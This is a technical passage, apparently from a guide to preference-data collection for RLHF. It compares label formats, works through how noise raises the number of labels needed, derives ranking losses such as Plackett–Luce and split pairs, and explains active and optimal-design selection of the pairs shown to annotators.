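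- *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), on computer-generated gestures, found that people completed a page of comparisons about 6 seconds faster than a page of ratings, whichever came first. Agreement was poor in both formats. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for comparisons and 0.14 for ratings.

In the most careful of the recent studies, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing pairs and by scoring each painting, with five specialists assigned to each category of painting. Kendall's W, a measure of how well several rankings agree (1 is perfect), was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but got only one score from each expert for each quality, which favours comparisons, but the advantage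 remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

The evidence that comparisons are more consistent is stronger than the evidence that they are quicker. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that, when every item gets equal attention, which format gives the smaller error for a given number of answers depends on how noisy each format is and on the range of the utilities, not on the number of items or labels. A small pilot can therefore settle the choice, and Shah and colleagues suggest trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known.

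### When the two formats contradict each other

Scores and comparisons seem to differ in what they measure, not just in how noisy they are. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. On 500 pairs labelled by people, the order implied by the scores matched the direct comparison only 40.6% of the time.

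That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because "equal" was an allowed answer and most of the mismatches involve a tie in one format. Annotators picked a winner in both formats for 41.5% of the pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of those, compared with the half expected by chance. The researchers concluded from the annotators' explanations that people weigh qualities differently in the two formats. In one example, annotators comparing two answers preferred the denser one, while those scoring them marked it down for its density.

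The difference also affects the trained system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the improvements were about 4 and 5 points respectively. A team should collect labels in the format closest to how users will judge the product, and be suspicious of an evaluation that uses the same format as the training data.

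### Best–worst scaling

The main evidence for best–worst scaling comes from *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). Crowd workers judged how positive 3,207 English words and phrases are, once on a nine-point scale and once by picking the most and least positive of four, with about 64,000 answers in each format. To measure reliability, the researchers split the answers into two random halves, ranked the terms from each half and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much wider for harder items. On positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

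Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many answers as the scale needed. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the two methods on number of answers, not on time, and a best–worst answer requires reading four items. By their figures, best–worst scaling saves time only if each answer takes less than 3.3 times as long as a score.

Best–worst questions may take about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category, according to an estimate by Glenn and colleagues cited in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024). In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), each best–worst question took 30 to 40 seconds, and experts who labelled the 60 expressions directly were at least five times as fast overall. On these numbers, a rating scale is the better choice for simple items, and best–worst scaling is worth the extra time only where scores are very unreliable. *Baby Bear* reaches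 a similar conclusion for product reviews, where a plain slider gave results close to those of repeated best–worst questions at a much lower cost.

Neither source timed best–worst questions against pairwise comparisons. If a comparison takes about as long as a score, as it did for captions, a ratio of 4.5 exceeds even the higher threshold of 3.58, so pairs are the better choice. This is weak evidence because it combines timings from different tasks.

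### Full rankings and long answers

There is less evidence on full rankings and best choices. No published study seems to have timed the same people making a comparison, a best choice and a ranking of the same model outputs, so nobody can say from measurements whether ranking four chatbot answers beats the threshold of 3.83. There is little evidence on errors either, though Han and colleagues found that having annotators drag four reviews into order gave noisier results than having them mark the best and worst with two columns of buttons.

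In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. If they spent most of that time reading, as the researchers suggest, the model above favours rankings, and possibly even best choices when the document is long.

It also favours asking more questions about text that the annotator has already read. When CH-Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to mark the passages they liked and disliked and explain why, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each before-and-after pair became a training example, giving 1,303 pairs instead of 277. Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on the plain comparisons, though the test had only 40 prompts.

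The time for a comparison also depends on how close the outputs are. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), an expert ordered 50 medical images by how bad their defects were. A sorting algorithm chose which pairs to show, which cut the number of comparisons from 1,225 to just over 200. Each comparison took 3.17 seconds instead of 1.23, presumably because sorting avoids most of the easy pairs, but the total time still fell from 25 minutes to under 11. Under Bradley–Terry, a comparison between outputs with equal scores gives about 5.5 times as much information as one between outputs whose scores differ by 3, so it would still give more information per second if it took 2.6 times as long.

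Since timings vary this much, anyone choosing between pairs and rankings should time a few dozen of each, using the annotators and outputs planned for the project, and vary which format comes first.

### What a label costs in money

Documented prices per label are rare. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), raters took an average of 106 seconds to choose between two sets of eight generated images, at an average cost of $0.50 per choice, or about $17 an hour. Three people judged each pair, bringing its cost to $1.50. At the same hourly rate, one of the 419-second comparisons of long answers would cost about $2.

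There seems to be no reliable public price for an expert's label. If a specialist earned $60 an hour and took seven minutes to check two long answers, each comparison would cost $7.

Commercial suppliers charge for more than the annotators' time. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 as of 2026, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks. He expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. If a buyer discards a quarter of all labels, each usable one costs a third more than the contract price per label. Bansal and colleagues paid about 1.3 cents per comparison for labels from GPT-3.5 in 2023.

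### How noise multiplies the labels needed

Suppose that annotators would choose A over B with probability ½ + δ if they paid full attention, but that a fraction e of all answers is flipped at random, for example by misclicks. The observed probability becomes

$$(1-e)\left(\tfrac12+\delta\right) + e\left(\tfrac12-\delta\right) = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\,\delta$$

The flips shrink the margin that we are trying to detect by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the random variation in each answer stays about the same. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed grows by a factor of about

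$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

This factor is 1.56 at e = 0.1, so 1,000 labels are as informative as 640 clean ones. At e = 0.25 it is 4, and 1,000 labels are as informative as 250 clean ones. At e = 0.5 the answers are random, and no number of labels is enough. An annotator who answers at random 10% of the time is right by chance in half of those cases, so e is 0.05 and the factor is 1.23.

The formula holds for outputs of similar quality. When one output is much better than the other, flips make estimates of the difference less precise than the formula predicts. An output that is 3 units better should win 95% of the time, but with e = 0.1 it wins only 86%, and measuring the difference with the same precision takes about four times as many labels as it would without flips.

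Noise also changes the break-even rule. If a tiring ranking task flips 10% of the implied comparisons and a simple comparison task flips none, a ranking of four is worth roughly 3.83 × 0.64, or 2.5, simple comparisons. To break even, the ranking can therefore take at most about 2.5 times as long as one comparison.

Agreement between annotators gives a quick estimate of the factor. If each pair has one right answer and two annotators independently choose the wrong one with probability e, they agree with probability A = (1 − e)² + e². Then (1 − 2e)² = 2A − 1, so the factor is 1/(2A − 1). In *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, student annotators agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful, which gives factors of 2.5 and 1.4. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a factor of 2.2. CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa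 of 0.47 on 100 items that all their annotators labelled, which implies about the same factor.

These factors are upper limits on the effect of carelessness, because careful people also disagree. They disagree about outputs that are almost equally good, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for, and sometimes they want different things.

### A second opinion or a new item

When labels are noisy, single labels on three new pairs are worth more than the majority label from asking three people about one pair. With e = 0.25, taking the majority of three reduces the error rate from 25% to 15.6%. In the units above, that majority label is worth 0.47 of a clean label, while the three single labels are worth 0.25 each, or 0.75 in total. With e = 0.1, the majority label is worth 0.89 and the three single labels are worth 1.92 in total.

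Part of the loss comes from discarding the vote count, since a 2–1 split is weaker evidence than a 3–0 vote. Keeping all three labels in the training data avoids this, but they still cover only one pair of outputs, whereas new pairs also cover new prompts. Sampling another pair from the policy takes almost no effort, so labeling a new pair is usually better for training than relabeling an old one. The exception is when prompts are scarce, for instance because experts have to write them.

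Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared using more distinct sets of four with collecting more answers per set. Reliability was nearly the same whenever the total number of answers was the same. But their new sets recombined the same 3,207 terms, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of covering new material.

Some teams still collect many labels for each pair. For *HPSv3* (2025), a reward model for images, 9 to 19 people judged each pair in the main part of the dataset, and the team kept only pairs with confidence above 95%. Annotators first had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 test questions. This produces very clean labels but is expensive, and the filter tends to remove close pairs, which carry the most information about small differences in quality. Such heavy repetition makes more sense for a test set, where a wrong label can distort every later measurement,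 than for training data on a tight budget.

### Disagreement that repetition does not remove

Suppose that 60% of people prefer short apologies, 40% prefer detailed ones, and each person would give the same answer every time. Asking more people brings the estimate closer to 60%, not 100%. The Bradley–Terry model fits a utility difference of 0.41 to these data, the same as if every person chose short apologies 60% of the time. A majority vote is worse because, with enough voters, it labels every such pair "short" and discards the minority's preference. Representing both groups requires a model of how people differ and labels that record who gave each answer.

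Whether to keep minority answers visible depends partly on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgement, those who supply evidence, and those who have authority of their own. A deviation from the instructions is an error to correct if annotators only stand in for the designers, but if they have their own authority, outvoting the minority needs a justification.

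Careless errors are fairly easy to catch with questions that have an obvious answer. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* used 100 such questions, in which one of the two image sets belonged to a different prompt. These checks do not separate close calls from differences in taste. In some cases where the paper's three annotators did not agree, both sets of images were relevant to the prompt.

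Asking the same person twice helps separate random error from real differences between people. If everyone shared the same utilities and differed only through random error, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer. If people repeat 90% of their own answers but agree with others on only 70%, the gap reflects real differences between them. The second question has to come late enough that the annotator has forgotten their first answer. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers score 180 terms twice, 37% of the scores changed, and the share grew with the time between the two answers.

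## Turning a ranking or a best choice into a training loss

Preference-training code usually expects one chosen and one rejected output, so a team that has collected rankings or best choices must split them into pairs or change the loss. Some methods use nearly all the information the annotator recorded, while others discard most of it or converge to the wrong utilities no matter how many labels the team collects.

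Suppose the annotator ranked the four apologies to the neighbour A, B, C, D, and the reward model currently predicts rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The order is right, but the gaps are half as large as those between the utilities assumed earlier (2, 1, 0 and −1).

### Four losses for one ranking

In the formulas below, $z_k$ is the score of the output that the annotator put in position $k$. This score is the predicted reward $r_\phi(x,y)$ for a reward model and $s_\theta(x,y)$ from the DPO loss for DPO-style training, so each formula covers both cases.

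The full Plackett–Luce likelihood adds up the losses of the successive best choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Under the predicted rewards, the probability of choosing A from all four is 0.46, of choosing B from the remaining three is 0.51, and of choosing C over D is 0.62. The negative logarithms are 0.79, 0.68 and 0.47, which sum to 1.94. For a top-m ranking, the sum stops after m terms.

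The second option is to split the ranking into all its pairs and apply the ordinary pairwise loss to each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairs}} = -\sum_{j<k} \log \sigma(z_j - z_k)$$

Three of the six pairs have a gap of 0.5 and a loss of 0.47 each. Two have a gap of 1 and a loss of 0.31 each, and the pair A and D has a gap of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. The total loss is 2.25.

A best choice supplies only the first term of the full likelihood, a softmax loss of the winner against everything on offer:

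$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

This gives 0.79. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model this way. Chen, Tan and colleagues proposed S-DPO for recommender systems in 2024. It applies a loss of this form directly to a policy. *STAIF* (2026), on training models to follow complex instructions, derives the same loss from Plackett–Luce by treating the label as a ranking with one output on top and the rest unranked.

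The simplest option keeps one chosen and one rejected output, usually the best and the worst:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{one}} = -\log \sigma(z_1 - z_K)$$

Here the loss is 0.20, and B and C play no part.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that in the DPO versions, the term β log Z(x) cancels at every stage of the ranking, just as it does for a pair. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the full version to train on ranked video captions.

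### Which outputs each loss pushes up or down

The table shows the push on each output's score, which is how fast the loss falls as that score rises. Training depends on this rate. The size of a loss is not very informative by itself, because the formulas add up different numbers of terms.

| Loss | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 1.94 | +0.54 | +0.22 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
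| All six pairs | 2.25 | +0.83 | +0.27 | −0.27 | −0.83 |
| Best against the rest | 0.79 | +0.54 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| A against D only | 0.20 | +0.18 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 |

*Push on each score, for predicted rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.*

The full likelihood and the six pairs move the outputs in the same directions. They differ mainly at the bottom of the ranking, where the full likelihood pushes D down harder than it pushes A up, because D loses at every stage. So if annotators sort the last few outputs carelessly, the full likelihood trains hardest on the least reliable part of their ranking. Stopping the sum after the first m positions avoids this.

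The best-choice loss pushes B down the most, although B is the second-best apology. It doesn't use the order of the losers, so it pushes each one down in proportion to its predicted chance of winning. If B really has its predicted 28% chance of winning, its push is +0.72 in 28% of labels and −0.28 in the rest, which averages to zero over many labels. But with a small budget, most prompts get only one label, so the correction has to come from labels on similar outputs to other prompts.

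In DPO-style training, the same pushes, multiplied by β, act on the log-probabilities of the outputs. The scores all start at zero there, so the best-choice loss first pushes A up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25. As training proceeds, the downward push concentrates on the losers that the policy has made relatively more likely. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) derives the gradients for best choices and top-m rankings.

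### Why shuffled pairs overfit

When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs from their InstructGPT rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each output appears in eight pairs, so one pass can update the network on the same text eight times.

They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example. The reward model stopped overfitting and predicted held-out labels much better. Training also took less compute, because the network scored each of the nine outputs once instead of once per pair.

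They also divided each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, which gives a ranking of nine the same weight as a ranking of four. That is too little, because the longer ranking holds about 3.2 times as much information when the outputs are equally good. Without the division, it would get too much weight, six times that of the shorter one (36 pairs against 6). The full likelihood needs no such adjustment.

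### Which pairs it is safe to keep

Using every pair takes a lot of computation when K is large. Keeping only some pairs takes less, but the choice of pairs affects whether the estimator is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true utilities as labels accumulate. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, split rankings into pairs to speed up the computation and found that some ways of splitting give consistent estimators under Plackett–Luce and others do not.

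*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) proves the exact condition. If a split compares the output in a given position with any lower-ranked output, it must compare that output with every lower-ranked one and weight those comparisons equally. Using all pairs meets this condition, as does comparing only the winner with each of the others, but using only adjacent pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D) does not.

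Suppose, for example, that A beats B two times out of three, B beats C two times out of three, and A beats C 80% of the time, as Bradley–Terry then requires. The true gap in utility between A and C is 1.39. Annotators rank all three outputs, and we keep only the adjacent pairs. When A and C are adjacent, A is on top only 73% of the time, because outputs are more likely to be adjacent when chance has brought them close together. With unlimited labels, the fitted gap between A and C converges to about 1.07 instead of 1.39.

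Keeping only the best and the worst errs in the other direction. A ranks first in 89% of the rankings that have A and C at the two ends, which gives a fitted gap of 2.08. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* proves that this split is inconsistent for rankings of three. It is still common, and Tang and Feng cite several academic studies that score a handful of outputs and train on the top and bottom ones.

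In this example, both shortcuts preserve the order but distort the gaps. If every gap were too large by the same factor, the effect on DPO would be the same as that of a smaller β, and tuning β would correct it. But the best-and-worst split inflates the gap between A and B by 74% and the gap between B and C by 26%, and no single β can correct both. A team that can use only one pair per ranking can avoid the bias by choosing the pair at random, regardless of the order.

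Wang and colleagues note that under Plackett–Luce, pairs from the same ranking are independent if they have no output in common, so a ranking of four outputs yields two independent comparisons if we pair up the outputs beforehand. They doubt that this holds for people. If it did, we could show an annotator several copies of A and of B in one long list and collect many independent comparisons from one answer, but no real annotator would provide them.

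### Unranked does not mean tied

When an annotator picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, the order of the other three is unknown. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probabilities of the six rankings that start with A sum to the probability that A comes first, so the best-choice loss already accounts for every possible order of B, C and D.

If we recorded the losers as ties, we would instead be claiming that they are equally good. The usual loss for a tie counts half a win for each side, so it is smallest when the two scores are equal. If we add three such ties to the best-choice loss in the example, the push on B becomes −0.63 and the push on D becomes +0.25. Training would then raise the reward model's score for D, the apology that calls the neighbour too sensitive, although the annotator rejected it.

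When users mark several outputs as good and the rest as bad, the order within each group is unknown. *Mult-DPO* (2026), on recommender systems, shows that the exact loss again needs no sum over the possible orders of the rejected items, but it does need one over the orders of the chosen items, of which there are 120 for five items. Mult-DPO therefore uses a simpler loss that is never smaller than the exact one, so reducing it also keeps the exact loss down. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025) takes a similar approach for an image generator used in online shopping, with a loss based on the probability of ranking every liked image above every disliked one.

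### What splitting costs

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the full likelihood with the sum over all pairs for training a reward model. They proved that, if the reward is a linear function of known features, both estimates converge to the true reward, and the full likelihood has the smaller error once there are enough labels. The sum over pairs is less efficient because it ignores the dependence among pairs from the same ranking, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) also notes.

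Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three features, between 10 and 500 rankings, and K = 4 or 9. The full likelihood gave smaller errors as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger for K = 9.

For outputs of equal quality, the size of the loss follows from the standard variance formula for such estimators. Splitting makes a ranking worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

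separate comparisons. This is 3.6 for a ranking of four, against 3.83 with the full likelihood, and 10.8 for a ranking of nine, against 12.3. Splitting therefore wastes about 6% of the information in the first case and 12% in the second, and the waste never exceeds a quarter. Someone with 1,000 rankings of four would gain about as much from switching to the full likelihood as from buying 65 more rankings.

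That gain is small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. Zhu and colleagues proved error bounds for both the full likelihood and split pairs. For small samples, the bound for the full likelihood gets worse as K grows, while the bound for split pairs does not, though they suspect that their analysis of the full likelihood is too loose. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports that Lee and colleagues found split pairs ran faster and performed better in practice.

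### When the policy needs pessimism

An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy. Convergence in the sense of Zhu and colleagues means that errors become small for the kinds of comparison that are common in the data. Errors may stay large for kinds of output that annotators rarely saw, so a policy that always picks the output with the highest predicted reward will tend to pick outputs whose predicted reward is too high.

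Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible outputs in which such a policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, however many labels it has. A pessimistic algorithm solves this problem by subtracting a penalty from each policy's predicted reward. The penalty is larger when the labels cover that policy's outputs poorly. If the labels cover the best policy's outputs well, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels.

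So pessimism matters when the labels cover the possible outputs unevenly. If they cover every kind of output well, maximising the predicted reward works too. A better loss does not remove the need for pessimism, because the same failure can occur with rankings. Large neural networks have no exact version of this penalty, but Zhu and colleagues see their result as a justification for the KL penalty in RLHF.

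### A test with rankings of three, four and five

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, compared the full likelihood with split pairs on identical rankings. It trained simulated robot arms, not text or image generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model, produced all the rankings. For each query, it ordered K images from the robot's attempts by how far the task had progressed.

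The arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. Each run lasted 100,000 simulated steps, divided into 200 rounds. The robot explored without labels in the first 18 rounds, and the model answered four queries in each of the other 182, for a total of 728. The researchers repeated every configuration with five random seeds and tested each final policy on 20 attempts.

| Labels | Training loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
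|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings, K = 3 | Full likelihood | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| | Split pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings, K = 4 | Full likelihood | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| | Split pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings, K = 5 | Full likelihood | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| | Split pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | Pairwise | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairwise, with written analysis first | Pairwise | 92% | 39% | 28% |
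| None (true reward) | – | 86% | 100% | 88% |

*Average success rates in* Beyond Pairwise Feedback.

Split pairs had the higher average in six of the nine matched comparisons, but none of the differences is reliable. The largest, for pressing the button with K = 5, had a p-value of 0.045, which rose to 0.405 after correction for multiple comparisons. The standard errors reach 22 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed even a large effect.

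Longer rankings did not clearly help either. A ranking of five near-equal images should be worth about 5.4 comparisons, but 728 such rankings gave no consistent advantage over 728 single comparisons. On the drawer task, pairwise labels already did as well as the true reward, which left little room for improvement. On the other two tasks, every method fell far short of the true reward, possibly because the model's rankings were inaccurate, though the researchers did not measure their accuracy.

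They also tried one ranking of three per round instead of four, on the drawer task only. Success fell to 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with split pairs. Individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%, so with this few labels, chance mattered more than the choice of loss.

### Results on text generators

Tang and Feng compared the losses on language models. They sampled five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, had a reward model rank them, and then trained the same model with different losses. Ordinary DPO used the best and worst of the five answers, and another version used every pair implied by a top-2 ranking. They also tested an alternative to Plackett–Luce that uses the order of the outputs but not the distances between them in utility. The win rates below are against older GPT-4 models on two sets of test questions, AlpacaEval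 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, except in the second-judge column, where GPT-5-mini did.

| Training loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, second judge | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
| All pairs from a top-2 ranking | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | – | 11.5 |
| Best against the rest | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 |
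| Top-2 Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 |
| Top-2, order only | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 3.5 |

*Win rates in Tang and Feng's experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.*

The best-choice and top-2 losses clearly beat DPO on raw win rates. But their advantage on AlpacaEval almost disappears after adjusting for answer length, and their advantage on Arena-Hard disappears with the second judge. The better scores may therefore be partly due to longer answers and the choice of judge.

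Training on all the pairs did worst and took more than seven times as long as DPO. A top-2 ranking of five implies seven pairs, so the training time suggests that each pair was a separate example, as in InstructGPT's first attempt. If so, the result is evidence against shuffling the pairs, but not against keeping them in the same batch.

The order-only loss assumes that the chance of picking an output falls by a fixed factor with each place it stands below the best. For a best choice, its training version is

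$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = w(x)\sum_{j=2}^{K} \sigma(z_j - z_1)$$

where w(x) is larger for prompts on which preferences are more consistent. Each rival can add at most w(x) to the loss, so a wrong label has limited influence. The push is strongest when two scores are close, whereas the pairwise logistic loss pushes hardest when the model strongly disagrees with the label. Even with plain best-against-worst pairs, the order-only loss reached 48.7% on AlpacaEval and 36.5% on Arena-Hard, about as good as Plackett–Luce with top-2 rankings. In these experiments, the shape of the loss mattered at least as much as the form of the label.

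Ranking more of the answers brought little improvement. With five answers and the order-only loss, ranking the best one, two, three or four gave Arena-Hard win rates of 36.3%, 37.2%, 37.7% and 37.4%, all within each other's margins of error. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to tell apart and add noise. The reward model ranked consistently, and tired people would probably add more noise.

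They also report that the order-only loss matched DPO's AlpacaEval scores with about 40% of the training data. DPO's pairs were the best and worst of five answers, so collecting them from people would also require someone to read all five. The result therefore doesn't mean that annotators would do 60% less work than pairwise comparisons would need.

There is less evidence for image generators. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) extends listwise training to diffusion models. HERO, an image-tuning method covered later, avoids these losses by rewarding images for their similarity to the one the annotator chose.

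## Choosing which outputs to show the annotator

A policy can easily produce a hundred outputs for one prompt. They form 4,950 pairs, and the budget may cover only one. Active selection scores every pair and shows the annotator the one with the highest score.

Most criteria need a rough estimate of each output's utility before anyone has labelled it. A common method is to train several small reward models on the labels collected so far, each from a different random starting point. The average of their predictions is the estimate, r, and the spread gives a margin of error, w, so the utility probably lies between r − w and r + w. The margin is usually small for outputs that resemble labelled ones and large for unfamiliar ones.

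Suppose the estimates for the four apologies are 1.0 ± 0.3 for A, 0.8 ± 0.3 for B, 0.3 ± 0.9 for C and −1.0 ± 0.8 for D. For each pair, let g be the difference between the two estimates and W the sum of the two margins. The true difference then probably lies between g − W and g + W.

| Criterion | Quantity to maximise | Pair selected | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | Any of the six | – |
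| Greatest uncertainty | σ(g + W) − σ(g − W) | C and D | 0.55 |
| Smallest predicted gap | −g | A and B | −0.2 |
| Largest predicted gap | g | A and D | 2.0 |
| Largest plausible gap | σ(g + W) | A and D | 0.96 |
| Most open order | W − g | B and C | 0.7 |
| Diversity | Typicality minus similarity | B and D | 0.40 |

*Pairs that each criterion selects from the four apologies.*

C and D have the widest margins, so C's chance of beating D could be anywhere from 40% to 95%. A and B have nearly equal estimates, which makes the annotator's answer hard to predict. The estimates for A and D are the furthest apart. The difference between B and C could be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.7, so their order is the least certain.

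### Typical outputs that differ from each other

The diversity criterion needs no utility estimates. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a method called AEPO that uses only a measure u of how similar two texts are. For a pair of outputs, it maximises

$$q(y_1) + q(y_2) - \lambda\, u(y_1, y_2)$$

Here q(y) is the output's total similarity to the other samples, divided by the number of samples, and λ sets the weight of diversity. A high q means the output is typical of what the policy produces. The 2024 paper treats this as a sign of quality, while the published version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (Jinnai and Honda, 2025), calls it representativeness.

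Suppose the similarities are 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, 0.6 for A and C, 0.4 for A and D, and 0.3 for D with either B or C. Then q is 0.45 for each of A and B, 0.40 for C, and 0.25 for D. With λ = 1, the pair A and B scores 0.10 because the two outputs are very similar, while the pair B and D scores 0.40.

Jinnai and Honda tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with 128 sampled outputs per prompt and a budget of two labelled outputs per prompt. One reward model supplied the labels, and another compared the trained policy with the starting model. AEPO's win rate was 60.3%, compared with 57.1% for random pairs and 55.3% for AEPO without the diversity term. Measured with a third reward model, the advantage over random pairs was about 1.5 points instead of 3.

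They also trained on the best and worst of all 128 outputs, which gave a win rate of 67.3% but took 64 times as many labels. With the original label budget, they could cover only one prompt in 64, and the win rate fell to 52.9%. Distant pairs were therefore useful, but not when finding them used up the budget.

### Designing the whole batch in advance

How useful a label is also depends on the information in the other labels. Methods from optimal design, a branch of statistics, therefore choose the whole batch of questions together. They usually assume that an output's utility is a weighted sum of d known features, such as length and tone, with unknown weights θ. A comparison then gives information about θ only through the features on which the two outputs differ.

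Suppose that for 99 of 100 prompts the two outputs differ only in length, and for the last prompt they differ only in tone. If the team picks prompts at random, only 1% of the labels provide information about tone. An optimal design assigns half of the labels to the last prompt, so the team can measure the effect of tone equally well with a fiftieth as many labels as random selection requires, but needs about twice as many to measure the effect of length.

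Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended this approach to rankings. For each prompt i, they take the K outputs and write the difference in features between every two of them as a column of a matrix $A_i$. If π(i) is the share of the budget that goes to prompt i, the design is the set of shares that maximises

$$\log\det V_\pi, \qquad V_\pi = \sum_i \pi(i)\, A_i A_i^{\top}$$

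A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights θ. The researchers proved that the same shares also minimise the uncertainty about the least certain ranking. With d features, a team needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different prompts, or 55 for ten features, though it may have to ask about each one many times.

These shares depend only on the features, not on any answers, so a team can send the whole batch to an annotation company at once. But the design can't account for how lopsided a comparison is, which affects how much can be learned from it.

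Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions with five answers each, using rankings simulated from a Plackett–Luce model. It ordered the answers as well after 150 rankings as the closest alternative did after 500. On 2,000 questions with two answers each, it needed 300 comparisons to match what the closest alternatives, including random choice, achieved with 1,000. The simulated annotators followed exactly the model that the method assumes, and the researchers did not train a language model on the results. The error bound they proved grows with the sixth power of K, though they note that it may not be tight.

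### Spending labels where the order is open

Reducing uncertainty everywhere can waste labels. In the apology example, A and D have a combined margin of 1.1, but A is almost certainly better. A and B have a combined margin of only 0.6, yet either could be the better one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore design for a different goal, which is to order every pair correctly. They choose the shares π that solve

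$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{\sqrt{z^{\top} H_\pi^{-1} z}}{|z^{\top}\theta|}$$

where z is the difference in features between the two outputs of a pair and $H_\pi$ is the Fisher information per label. The numerator is the uncertainty about the pair's utility difference, and the denominator is the size of that difference. A pair whose outputs are far apart can tolerate a wide margin.

Since θ is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. It estimates θ, drops every pair whose order is now clear, and uses the next batch of questions to compare the remaining pairs. At the end, the annotator answers all the questions from these rounds again, because the algorithm's guarantee holds only for questions chosen without seeing the answers.

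Zhao and Jun proved that, with high probability, the result orders every pair correctly, and they gave an upper bound on the number of labels this takes. They also proved a lower bound on the number any method needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of the upper bound is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding term of the lower bound if no utility difference exceeds 3, and at most about 19 times if differences go up to 5.

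They also give a simpler rule, which is to label the pair with the largest W − g. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a utility difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. A rule based only on the width of the margins needs on the order of 10,000 labels, because it labels every pair as many times as the hardest one requires. The simpler rule needs on the order of 200.

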